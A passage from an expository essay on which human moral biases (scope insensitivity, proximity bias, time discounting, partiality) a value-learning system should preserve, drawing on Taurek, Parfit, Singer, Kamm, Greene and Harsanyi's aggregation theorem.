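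Gilad Feldman, a co-author of both replications, also points to a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results that found a correlation of only 0.05. When he and his colleagues corrected for journals' preference for positive findings, it fell to 0.002. So there may be almost no favouritism towards identified victims for a learner to discard. This isn't evidence against scope insensitivity, because the people in Atlanta weren't giving to an identified bird.

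### Dividing up the choice

Each person in the bird study saw one number, so none of them gave inconsistent answers. The inconsistency appears when one decision-maker applies all the answers. Suppose a wildlife agency uses the survey's averages for every decision, regardless of what it has already bought. It will pay $78 for a project that saves 20,000 birds, so it will pay $780 for ten such projects offered one at a time, each saving different birds. It will pay only $88 for the same ten offered as a package. A contractor who knew this would sell the projects separately and collect an extra $692 for saving the same 200,000 birds.

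There are two obvious repairs.

| How the agency values birds | One project (20,000) | Package of ten (200,000) | Ten projects in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh at each decision | $78 | $88 | $780 |
| In proportion to the number | $78 | $780 | $780 |
| Levelling off in the total | $78 | $88 | $88 |

If value is proportional to the number of birds, every bird is worth the same amount, but the survey doesn't determine that amount. The answers about 2,000 birds imply 4 cents a bird, and the answers about 200,000 imply less than a twentieth of a cent. So 200,000 birds could be worth $8,000 or $88, depending on which answers the learner uses to set the value per bird.

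If value levels off, the first 20,000 birds are worth $78 and the other 180,000 are worth $10 in total, so the agency pays $78 for the first project and $10 for the remaining nine combined. A logarithmic curve that adds $10 for every tenfold increase in birds would produce this pattern, and it fits the three averages about as well as their imprecision allows. Researchers have also fitted logarithmic curves to some language models' values.

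Both repairs satisfy the axioms, so coherence permits near-indifference to the last 180,000 birds. It rules out only a value that depends on how someone divides up the choice. The people in Atlanta may always have held a value that levels off as the number of birds grows, since nobody asked them to pay ten times.

But levelling off has odd consequences. The agency must keep a running total and decide whether to include birds that somebody else saved last year. If it includes them, the next 20,000 may be worth almost nothing. The agency also becomes very cautious if it uses the dollar figures as utilities. It prefers saving 20,000 birds for certain to an 88% chance of saving 200,000, because 0.88 × $88 is about $77, less than the figure for 20,000. An agency with proportional values would take the gamble at any chance above 10%. On the logarithmic curve, the first bird alone is worth about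 $35.

These consequences are easier to accept if people care about the population than if they care about each bird. Someone who wants plenty of waterfowl has little reason to pay to save a few thousand more once the population is safe. But if someone minds each bird's death, it is hard to see why the 150,000th should matter less than the first, since the order in which the birds are counted is arbitrary.

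The agency could also keep all its original answers by redescribing the outcomes so that ten small rescues count as different from one large rescue. That description would fit people who are buying moral satisfaction, since ten contributions may satisfy them more than one. But a learner that adopted it would have a reason to split every rescue into small ones, which doesn't seem to be what anyone wanted for the birds.

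### Which repair people choose

Psychologists have compared how people judge an option alone (separate evaluation) and next to another (joint evaluation). Erlandsson describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which people who saw only one number offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. When they saw both numbers, they offered almost twice as much for 200. The usual explanation is that a number means little without something to compare it with. The same thing happens with ordinary goods. People offered more for a dictionary in perfect condition than for one with twice as many entries and a torn cover when they saw only one of them, but not when they saw both.

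Joint evaluation also weakens the preference for helping a single victim. In a 2005 study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people gave more to one child than to a group of children when they saw only one appeal, and equal amounts when they saw both. When they had to choose, they chose the group more often. The finding that people gave more to one child calls for caution because replications of related work have failed. In Erlandsson's studies, people did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones.

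When people notice the conflict, they mostly give answers that reflect the numbers. This is good evidence that they regard some of their insensitivity as a mistake, though treating the side-by-side answer as the real one is still a normative assumption. Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants them to notice when only the number varies. Valuing 200 bears twice as much as 100 is consistent with proportional value, but it doesn't show that value stays proportional across a hundredfold difference.

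Agreeing that more lives matter more does not settle how much to give. Small and colleagues taught people that donors tend to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. People then gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so their giving became more consistent but fell in total. The failed replication makes this result doubtful, because if identified victims attract no extra giving, the lesson had little to correct. The possibility still matters for a learner, which can remove an inconsistency by lowering the high values just as well as by raising the low ones.

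### Taurek's case against counting

Insensitivity to numbers may sometimes be correct. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he has a small supply of a drug that six strangers need to live. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

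Taurek thinks he could permissibly save David instead of the five if David were his friend. But merely liking David could not cancel a real duty to the five, just as it could not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to them. Taurek concludes that there was no duty to save the five. Similarly, if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and Taurek sees no reason why someone else may not take David's side.

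Taurek's deeper argument is that losses to different people do not add up. If David is told that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only one life, as David would. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire before one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and that does not depend on how many others suffer the same loss.

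In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that the permissions in these cases are agent-relative: they depend on who is acting. Someone may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life because the arm is theirs. It does not follow that a bystander, who would lose nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Similarly, David may save himself, and a friend may save him to avoid a terrible loss, but everyone else should save the five.

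Parfit also defends adding up suffering across people. He argues that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, in the same sense, whether one person has all fifty or fifty people have one each. Whether many small harms can outweigh one large one is a further dispute. Parfit and Taurek both appeal to equality. Parfit writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," while Taurek thinks equal concern requires giving each person an equal chance of being saved.

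Parfit's reply about permissions seems to defeat the argument from friendship. His reply about headaches is less conclusive, because Taurek can accept that five deaths involve more loss and still deny that anyone has a stronger claim to rescue.

### Whether Taurek's view is coherent

In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) tests Taurek's view against transitivity. Suppose a drug can save Betty, who needs all of it, or both Aaron and Alex, who need half each. On Taurek's view, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. By transitivity, saving Aaron alone must then be at least as good as saving both. But saving both is plainly better, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody.

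The philosopher Weyma Lübbe tried to avoid the conflict by ranking Aaron's rescue below Betty's, because saving only Aaron wastes half the drug and lets Alex die needlessly. Muñoz answers with a larger case in which Aaron, Alex and Alice need a third of the drug each, and Betty and Boris need half each. Saving only Aaron, only Betty, or only Aaron and Alex would each let someone die needlessly, so waste no longer distinguishes these options and the conflict returns.

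Muñoz solves this by giving each outcome a separate score for each person. In the three-person case, saving Aaron and Alex scores (1, 1, 0), saving Aaron alone scores (1, 0, 0) and saving Betty scores (0, 0, 1). One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher for someone and lower for nobody. This reproduces Taurek's verdicts without any cycle in which each outcome is better than the next, but no single utility scale can represent those verdicts. One could also call Betty's rescue incomparable with the other two outcomes instead of equally good. The view would then satisfy transitivity but violate completeness, as do the preferences of the person who cannot rank the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

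Michael Otsuka argues that denying the importance of numbers leads to inconsistent choices. His argument assumes that a serious harm to one person is worse than a less serious harm to another, but Taurek would not accept even that one person's death is worse than another's loss of an arm. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, develops an improved argument aimed specifically at Taurek. Muñoz considers the threat of cycles unsettled.

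Muñoz thinks Taurek's view is strange because it holds that numbers never count, however large they are. He describes a moderate version in which numbers count once the difference in size between the two groups passes some margin. With a margin of ten lives, a rescuer could toss a coin between saving one person and saving five, but would have to save a hundred people rather than one.

Taurek wrote about people, but his reasoning can be extended to the bird survey. He holds that what someone should sacrifice for a group depends on what each member stands to lose, not on the size of the group. That would justify offering the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If both rescues cost the same and the larger one included all the birds in the smaller, he would still have to prefer the larger, because it is better for the extra birds. People do much the same when they offer similar sums for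 different numbers of birds if they see each number alone, but favour the larger number if they see both. A learner that puts every option on a single scale has to treat part of this behaviour as a mistake, while one that allows for incomparable options could accept all of it by treating money and birds as only roughly comparable.

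## Does caring more about what is near survive?

Someone with a proximity bias treats individuals differently, which someone indifferent to numbers need not do. The best-known argument against favouring people who are physically near is in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972).

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was expected to reach £440 million. The philosopher Peter Singer, writing that month, inferred that the British government valued the aircraft about thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. He meant this as a criticism, but a value learner that inferred values from spending would reach the same conclusion and treat it as what Britain wanted.

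### Singer's pond

Singer's argument has four premises, which *Study Guide*, an online companion to the essay, separates:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving money.
3. They can do so by giving up things of no moral significance, such as new clothes that they don't need for warmth.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it.

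It follows that people who buy such clothes instead of giving to famine relief are doing something wrong, not just missing a chance to be generous. Singer also defends a stronger fourth premise, which requires any sacrifice that is not comparable in importance to the harm it prevents. Under that premise, people would have to keep giving at least until they began to cause serious suffering to themselves or their dependants.

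Singer supports the fourth premise with a case in which a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, although he will get his clothes muddy. The case alone doesn't establish the premise, because a narrower rule, that people must rescue those in front of them, would lead to the same judgment. Singer excludes the narrower rule by arguing that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality or equality cannot discriminate against a person merely for being far away.

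Singer allowed that distance can matter indirectly. People may understand their neighbours' needs better and be able to help them more effectively, which would be a reason to help neighbours first. But he thought that by 1971 relief organisations could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could get it to someone on the same block. A learner that estimates how likely its help is to work can keep this reason for helping neighbours without any proximity bias.

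### Three judgements in tension

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, describes the conflict as one between three judgements that most people share:

- Refusing to save the child in the pond is seriously wrong.
- Refusing to give to famine relief is not seriously wrong.
- How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to the duty to help them.

These three judgements are consistent on their own, but they come into tension if we accept the philosopher Peter Unger's claim that conspicuousness explains why people judge the two refusals differently. If nothing else could justify the difference, we must give up at least one of the judgements.

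| Judgement given up | What one must then accept |
|---|---|
| Refusing to save the child is seriously wrong | Letting a child drown to keep one's clothes clean is at most a minor fault |
| Refusing to give is not seriously wrong | Most people in rich countries are doing something seriously wrong |
| Conspicuousness is irrelevant | A duty to help can shrink because the suffering is easier to overlook |

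Giving up any one of them restores consistency, so consistency alone doesn't determine which one to give up. Singer and Unger give up the judgement about famine relief. *Fellow Strangers* describes them as treating the effect of distance as "a sort of moral optical illusion" in which people see their duty clearly when the child is near and miss it when the child is far away. But the illusion could instead be that nearness makes a duty look larger than it is.

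Huemer describes how a moral sceptic would respond to Singer and Unger's analysis, on which, as he presents it, failing to give away almost all of one's wealth is morally comparable to murder. The sceptic does not find this obviously more plausible than denying one of the other two judgements, and so suspends judgement. Huemer is not a sceptic, and thinks that some intuitions deserve less trust because of what causes them. A learner with money to distribute cannot suspend judgement in any case, since keeping the money is also a choice.

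It could keep all three judgements if it found another difference between the cases. *Study Guide* lists repeatability among the objections to Singer. A passer-by rarely meets more than one drowning child, but a donor will face another appeal tomorrow. A rule of always helping would cost the passer-by one suit and the donor nearly everything. The two refusals would differ if the outcome descriptions included the cost of following the rule. This seems a good reason why people need not give everything, but it does not explain why they may give nothing.

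The conflict is a failure of systematic coherence. The formal axioms don't help resolve it, because a person can satisfy them while valuing a neighbour's life above a stranger's.

### What the experiments found

Jay Musen and the psychologist Joshua Greene looked for the feature that makes people judge such cases differently, and Greene reports their results in *Moral Tribes* (2013). In one story, participants imagined being on holiday in a developing country, safe in a cottage in the hills, when a typhoon devastated the coast. They could help by giving money to a relief effort. In another version, they imagined being at home while a friend in the cottage described the disaster and showed it to them live through a smartphone, and they could donate online. When participants imagined being in the country, 68% said they had an obligation to help, compared with 34% when they imagined being at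 home.

In every version the victims were foreigners, the money went through a reputable organisation, and other people could help too. Musen and Greene also controlled for whether the need was a sudden emergency and whether someone else had caused it. These controls answer several common objections to Singer's comparison. Greene concludes that people's sense of obligation depends heavily on physical distance "or other factors along these lines".

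Greene (2013) explains in *Deep Pragmatism*, a talk about the same research, that each version went to a separate group, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. He concedes that he cannot disprove the view that being present really creates an obligation, but he doubts it because distance sounds absurd as a reason. If a friend asked whether to help the typhoon victims, it would be strange to reply that it depends how many feet away they are.

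Giving What We Can's *The Economics of Morality* (2015) goes further and calls physical proximity the only salient difference between the two versions. That is too strong, because someone on the hillside also learns of the disaster more directly than someone watching a friend's video. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann investigated this kind of problem in a 2013 paper, which *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, discusses in detail. They pointed out that earlier studies had let distance vary together with other things:

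- how effective the help would be
- whether the helper had to cross the distance
- whether the victims belonged to the helper's own group
- how salient the victims' need was

When Nagel and Waldmann accounted for such factors in a series of experiments, distance itself made no difference to how obligated people felt to help. People felt slightly more obligated in some near cases, but this was because of what Nagel and Waldmann call informational directness, or how directly the victim's suffering reaches the person who could help. They report that their experiments had considerable statistical power, so they would probably have detected a sizeable effect of distance.

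Directness may also explain the typhoon result, though perhaps not all of it, since Nagel and Waldmann describe a slight difference and Musen and Greene found one of 34 percentage points. A tourist might also feel they owe something to the country they are visiting.

If people's answers depend on directness, a learner that attributes them to distance will generalise wrongly. It will give little weight to a faraway village on a live video link and full weight to a neighbour who appears only as a line in a spreadsheet, while the people it learned from would do the reverse.

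The teaching notes conclude that these findings undermine Singer's argument unless his defenders can find another irrelevant factor that sways people. But this objection applies to a reconstruction of the argument, in which people's verdicts are unreliable because they vary with distance. Singer himself derives a duty to give from four premises, and needs no premise about why people judge as they do. Huemer's conflict also survives, because directness is close to what Unger calls conspicuousness and seems no better a reason for neglecting someone.

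### Kamm's defence of distance

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues in *Intricate Ethics* that distance can matter in itself. In her Near Alone case, a visitor to a foreign country passes a pond where many children are drowning. Nobody else knows, and the visitor can save one child by putting $500 into a machine that scoops the child out. In Far Alone, the children are drowning in a distant part of the same country, and the same payment will save one. Kamm thinks the visitor has a stronger obligation in Near Alone because the children are nearer, not because they are more salient.

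Kamm accepts that an intuition of this kind needs a theory behind it. Her theory starts from a view many philosophers hold, that people may give their own interests and projects more weight than these have from an impartial point of view. Someone who uses this permission treats their own position in the world as special. Kamm suggests that they may then also acquire a duty to take care of what is associated with them, including the area near their means of helping.

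Nagel and Waldmann tested Kamm's two cases and found that people might feel slightly more obliged in Near Alone, but because of directness rather than distance. If they are right, Kamm's theory tries to explain an intuition that people do not have. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* adds that she offers the theory only as a possibility. It is also unclear why a permission to favour one's own projects should create a duty towards a patch of ground instead of the people those projects affect.

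*Moral Tribes* gives a different explanation of why ignoring a nearby child seems so much worse than ignoring a distant one. Someone who lets a child drown in front of them to save a suit is a moral monster, while someone who buys a suit instead of donating is not. Greene argues that this is a difference in character. Most people cannot ignore a child in plain view, so anyone who can is abnormal, but it does not follow that the duty to a distant child is weaker. A learner trained on ratings of blame could easily learn the difference in character as a difference in duty.

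Even if Kamm is right, her theory gives a machine little reason to favour what is near. The theory depends on people being permitted to lead their own lives. A system that distributes aid on behalf of millions of people presumably has no life of its own to protect, and no single place is near all of them.

### Discounting that reverses itself

People also seem to feel less obligation to those distant in time. The essay *Moral Distance* gives the example of people in the thirtieth century. Consistency does rule out at least some forms of this intuition.

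Psychologists often describe how people value delayed benefits with a hyperbola. In its simplest form, a benefit of size A after a delay of D years has the value

V = A / (1 + D)

This value falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Economists more often assume a constant rate, at which every year of delay shrinks the value by the same proportion. If each year leaves 60% of the value, then

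V = A × 0.6^D

Suppose a health ministry must choose between a programme that saves 100 people and one that starts a year later and saves 150. The table gives the value of each programme if the earlier one starts now and if it starts in ten years.

| Method | Start of earlier programme | Value of saving 100 | Value of saving 150 a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Now | 100 | 75 |
| Hyperbolic | In ten years | 9.1 | 12.5 |
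| Constant rate | Now | 100 | 90 |
| Constant rate | In ten years | 0.60 | 0.54 |

With hyperbolic discounting, the ministry prefers saving 100 people now to saving 150 a year from now, but prefers saving the 150 when both dates are far off. If it chooses in 2026 between saving 100 people in 2036 and 150 in 2037, it will pick the 150. When 2036 arrives, it will want to switch, although only the date has changed. A contractor could charge it a fee in 2026 to exchange the smaller programme for the larger one, and another in 2036 to change back. The ministry would then have paid two fees and be left with the programme it started with.

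With a constant rate, this reversal never happens. The later programme is always worth 90% as much as the earlier one, because ten more years of delay multiply both values by the same number. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that only a constant rate prevents reversals if a benefit's weight depends solely on its delay. Ruling them out for every pair of benefits requires each extra year of delay to shrink the value by the same proportion, so the weights after 0, 1, 2 and 3 years must be 1, r, r² and r³.

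The ministry could also avoid reversals by fixing its weights to calendar dates. If it kept using its 2026 weights in 2036, it would still prefer to save the 150. But this would make 2026 permanently special, which is hard to justify even for someone who cares most about the present.

The axioms of formal coherence do not by themselves forbid the reversal, because they apply to preferences at a single time. The ministry's preferences fit one utility function in 2026 and another in 2036. It lacks coherence over time, which matters to any agent that makes plans and has to carry them out.

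Favouring people nearby in space does worse on a similar test. Time brings both programmes closer by the same amount, but a traveller moves closer to some people and further from others. Someone who weights equal needs by nearness will favour Lagos over Lima while in Lagos and reverse that preference in Lima, whatever formula they use. Kamm could reply that arriving somewhere creates new obligations, much as making a promise does, so the traveller's duties have changed and the reversal is not inconsistent.

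### How removing the reversal can make things worse

A learner with a constant rate cannot fit both of the hyperbolic ministry's answers. Preferring 100 lives now to 150 next year requires r to be less than two-thirds, but preferring 150 lives in eleven years to 100 in ten requires it to be more than two-thirds. As in the charity's survey, which answer the learner fails to fit may depend on how often each question was asked.

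If it keeps the answer about the present and sets r at 0.6, it will care far less about the distant future than the ministry did. Under the hyperbola, saving one person now is worth as much as saving 11 people in ten years or 51 in fifty. At the constant rate, it is worth as much as saving about 165 people in ten years or more than 100 billion in fifty. The learner has removed an inconsistency by making its neglect of future people much worse, which the axioms allow.

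People's judgements about saving lives show some of this pattern. In surveys from the early 1990s, Maureen Cropper and her colleagues asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives immediately and ones that would save more lives later. Their answers implied a much higher annual discount rate over five years than over a hundred. Shane Frederick reported in 2003 that other ways of asking produced very different rates, so these figures are weak evidence of how much people care about future lives.

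### The ethical case against discounting lives

Many reasons for discounting future benefits have nothing to do with proximity bias. Money is worth less to people who will be richer, and a distant benefit may never arrive. Pure discounting, however, gives a life less weight merely because it comes later, even when the benefit is certain and just as large.

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. His objection about time resembles Singer's about space. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* combines the two in an ideal of giving individuals equal weight wherever and whenever they live, but acknowledges that people fall well short of it.

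Suppose a company buries a drum of poison that will eventually leak and kill a child. The child loses as much whether the drum lasts ten years or five hundred. Yet at a pure discount rate of 1% a year, a death in five hundred years counts for about 1/145 of a death today. By the same reasoning, an official in 1526 could have treated the death of someone alive now as less than a hundredth as bad as a death in his own time. Nothing about people alive now seems to justify this.

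One objection is that without discounting, the present generation might have to sacrifice almost everything for the enormous number of people who could live later. This supports, at most, a limit on what people must give up for others, not the conclusion that later lives matter less. Discounting would be a poor way to set such a limit, because it also reduces the weight of harms that the present generation could avoid with almost no sacrifice.

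A more technical objection is that giving all generations equal weight may itself be incoherent. Peter Diamond, the economist who devised the argument about fair lotteries, proved in 1965 that if the future is endless, no continuous ranking of possible futures can treat all generations equally and also count every gain to a single generation as an improvement. (In a continuous ranking, tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps.) This is a real difficulty for equal weight, but it depends on the future being certain to go on forever. If humanity has some chance of dying out each year, a planner can give less weight to later benefits because they may never occur. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, did this by discounting later benefits by 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction.

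## Does partiality to family, friends and compatriots survive?

Partiality is more stable than proximity bias, which changes a person's preferences whenever they travel. Partiality follows relationships instead of distance, so a mother who favours her daughter still does so from the other side of the world.

It is also formally coherent. Suppose the mother gives her daughter's welfare a weight of 5 and every other child's a weight of 1. Her utility function is

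U = 5 × (her daughter's welfare) + 1 × (the total welfare of all other children)

If each life saved adds 1 unit of welfare, she would save her daughter rather than four other children, but six other children rather than her daughter. These preferences contain no cycle, so no contractor could exploit them to keep taking her money.

Her view can also be systematically coherent if she states it as a general principle, such as "Every parent may give extra weight to their own child", which applies to her neighbour as much as to her. "My daughter matters more than other children" explains very little because it is about one particular person.

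The mother's value is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on who is acting. Saving her daughter is worth 5 to her and 1 to her neighbour, whereas an agent-neutral value would be the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that common-sense morality recognises duties to friends, relatives, colleagues and fellow citizens that people do not owe to everyone. Philosophers often cite these duties against consequentialism, the view that people should always bring about the best outcome, because consequentialism ranks outcomes the same way for everybody. The axioms of formal coherence don't require two people to share a ranking, so partiality becomes a problem only when a learner has to serve both the mother and her neighbour with a single scale.

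### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining many people's utility functions into one. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the four axioms of formal coherence.
2. The preferences of whoever chooses for the group obey them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.

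It follows that the group must rank lotteries by the expected value of

W = Σ wᵢUᵢ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ is a positive weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this using an example in which Ann and Bob each receive a fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's own scale a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple scores 0.6 for Ann, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Suppose a strawberry scores 0.8 for Bob. On the group's scale, bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. Suppose also that a banana for one and a coconut for the other scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

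1. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's view matters. An apple for her is as good as a 60% chance of a banana, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the group.
2. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. One decides whether Ann and Bob both get the apple and strawberry or both get coconuts. The other decides which of them gets their fruit while the other person gets a coconut. Each person has the same 50% chance either way, so the Pareto principle makes the two tosses equally good.
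4. The toss that picks one winner is worth ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35. The toss that treats them alike is worth half the score of giving both their fruit, so that score must be 0.7, which equals 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8.

The third step is the most open to doubt. One toss always leaves one person worse off than the other, and someone who cares about equal outcomes could prefer the toss that never does. Diamond's doctor, who would rather toss a coin for the kidney than choose a patient, rejects the second premise instead, because her preference violates independence. But a learner gains little freedom by violating the Pareto principle only slightly. Nascimento proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) that if the violations stay within some bound, the group's utility function stays within half that bound of a weighted sum.

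The theorem allows unequal weights. If a banana for Ann alone had scored 0.9 and a banana for Bob alone 0.1, all three premises would still hold, and giving both their fruit would score 0.62. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use the theorem to defend something close to utilitarianism, but concede that they do not show that the weights are equal.

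Weighting everyone equally requires the further premise that swapping two people's positions doesn't change how good an outcome is. That premise requires a common scale for utility, since doubling every number in Ann's utility function has the same effect as doubling her weight. Harsanyi thought he didn't need to assume equality separately. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* recounts his view that a person's impersonal preferences, meaning those they would have if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone, must average everyone's utilities if they are rational. But those equal chances seem to bring in the assumption of equality.

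### Adding up partial people

Even with equal weights, W need not treat people equally, because the utility functions it sums may already be partial. If person i gives person j's welfare a weight of aᵢⱼ, the total weight on j's welfare in W is the sum of wᵢaᵢⱼ over all i.

Suppose four people each give a weight of 5 to their own welfare and that of their kin, and 1 to everyone else's. A learner adds up their utility functions with equal weights. The table shows the total weight each person's welfare receives.

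| Group | Person | From self | From kin | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of siblings | Each of the four | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Three relatives and one person alone | Each relative | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Three relatives and one person alone | The person alone | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

With two pairs of siblings, partiality cancels out. All four people favour their own families, and the learner favours nobody.

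In a group made up of a family of three and a loner, partiality returns and favours those with more family ties. If a drug would give one of the relatives five more months of life or the loner nine, the learner gives it to the relative, because it weights the relative's months at 16 and the loner's at 8, and 16 × 5 is more than 8 × 9. Nobody in the group believes that people with larger families deserve more medicine. The three relatives just want to look after each other, and the loner would want the same for any relatives of their own.

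Favouring compatriots has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the world consists of two countries, one of 60 million people and one of 10 million, and everyone gives each compatriot a weight of 5 and each foreigner a weight of 1. When these weights are added up, each citizen of the larger country gets 310 million and each citizen of the smaller one gets 110 million, a ratio of about 2.8 to one. If the learner surveys only the larger country, the ratio rises to five to one.

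A designer could repair this in several ways, all of which Harsanyi's theorem allows:

- The learner could count each household once. The family's shared preference and the loner's would then have equal weight, and everyone would receive 6. But the family of three would also have no more say than the loner on where to build a road.
- It could scale each person's weights to add up to the same total, so that nobody gains influence by caring about more people. Each relative would still receive about 31% more than the loner.
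- It could ignore what people want for others and count only what they want for themselves, which gives everyone 5. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that counting preferences about other people's shares amounts to double counting.

The last repair is the cleanest, but it discards partiality before the learner has combined anything. It also discards generosity to strangers, which few people would call a bias.

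### A shared permission

All four people agree that everyone may favour their own family. The sum cannot represent that agreement, because the value it assigns to each person's welfare does not depend on who is acting or whose relative that person is.

To preserve partiality, a learner would have to learn the principle behind it as well as the weights. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a model of how children might do this. The model observes a few people's choices and infers how much weight each of them gives to general categories of people, so it can predict how someone would treat relatives it has never observed. A system built this way could give a mother advice that favours her daughter and give her neighbour advice that favours his son.

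In the same model, two pressures change a learner's own values. One is to match the values of people the learner cares about, which tends to average weights across a society. The other is to make general principles consistent with particular attachments. Someone who grows fond of one member of a group they had valued little may come to value the whole group more. Coherence pressure can therefore widen concern that starts as partiality, but the person could also restore consistency by treating their friend as an exception.

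A permission is also hard to place on a single scale. Many people think a father may save either his own child or two strangers' children. Most people think he would still have a choice if there were three strangers' children. His options are therefore incomparable, like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to people and groups who cannot rank every pair of options. It replaces the single weighted sum of utilities with a set of weighted sums. A learner that used such a set could recommend an option only when it scores highest on every sum, and otherwise leave the choice to the person concerned. It would still need a rule for cases where it has to act itself and no option scores highest on all of them.

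### When partiality defeats itself

Suppose the learner does advise everyone to put those close to them first. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, argued that if everyone succeeds in doing this, they can all achieve less for those people than if no one had.

Two parents can each give their own child a benefit of 10 or the other's child a benefit of 20. Neither can affect what the other does. The table shows what the mother's child receives.

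| The mother's choice | If the father helps his own child | If the father helps her child |
|---|---|---|
| Help her own child | 10 | 30 |
| Help his child | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a mother and a father from different families can each give either 10 units of benefit to their own child or 20 to the other's. Whatever the father does, the mother's child gets 10 more if she helps her own, and the same is true for him. If both help their own, each child gets 10, when each could have had 20. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, except that neither parent is selfish.

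Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Adams (1989) sets out this definition in a critical notice of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Adams also explains that a theory telling people to pursue their own interests can be collectively self-defeating too, but Parfit thinks that only common-sense morality thereby fails in its own terms. This is because a morality is supposed to work when everyone follows it, whereas the self-interest theory tells each individual what is rational for them.

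He proposes revising partial morality for such cases, so that people should do whatever would best achieve their partial aims if everyone did it. Each parent should therefore help the other's child. Both parents can still care most about their own child, who gets more through this exchange.

Both parents prefer the exchange by their own standards. With weights of 5 and 1, each parent values the outcome at 60 if both help their own children and 120 if both help each other's. Any learner that respects the Pareto principle will therefore recommend the exchange, whatever weights it gives the parents. But a learner that adds up their utility functions will recommend that the mother help the father's child even if only she has anything to give, because the two children have equal weight in the sum and 20 is more than 10. Parfit's repair does not require this, because her own child would get nothing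 in return.

One objection is that partial morality gives parents duties to act, not outcomes to achieve, so nothing failed when each parent looked after their own child as they should. Parfit replies by distinguishing the formal aim of avoiding wrongdoing, which both parents achieve, from the substantive aims that a morality gives people, such as that their children do well. His reply is convincing for medicine, because a parent whose child is ill wants the child to get the drug and hardly cares who supplies it. It is much less convincing for bedtime stories, because part of their value is that parents read to their own children, and two parents would lose this if they swapped children to give each child a better reader.

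The repair also depends on what other people do. If the mother helps the father's child and he does not help hers, her child gets nothing. Parfit's answer in *Reasons and Persons* was that people should cooperate only when they have reason to believe that enough others will. Defenders of common-sense morality can add that it already allows parents to make agreements and requires them to keep their word, so it may need less revision than he thought. Such agreements help two parents who can talk to each other, but not millions who cannot. Parfit (1986) still held that special obligations are often self-defeating in this way.

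Education raises a similar problem when parents compete for a fixed number of university places. If every family pays for tutors, the children may end up in the same order as before, and the families will have less money and free time. In *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance*, Svozil (2026) traces a related conflict to the physicist Paul Dirac, who observed that parents' sacrifices for their children are incompatible with an equal chance for every child. Svozil describes a compromise by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who defend reading to one's children and spending time with them but find elite private schooling and large untaxed inheritances much harder to justify. Their distinction fits Parfit's argument, because a parent's time with a child is valuable partly because it comes from that parent, while much of the value of an elite school comes from getting ahead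 of other children.

### Why partiality might be right

So far we have treated partiality as a preference for a learner to accommodate. Some philosophers think it is also correct, and that a morality without it would be worse.

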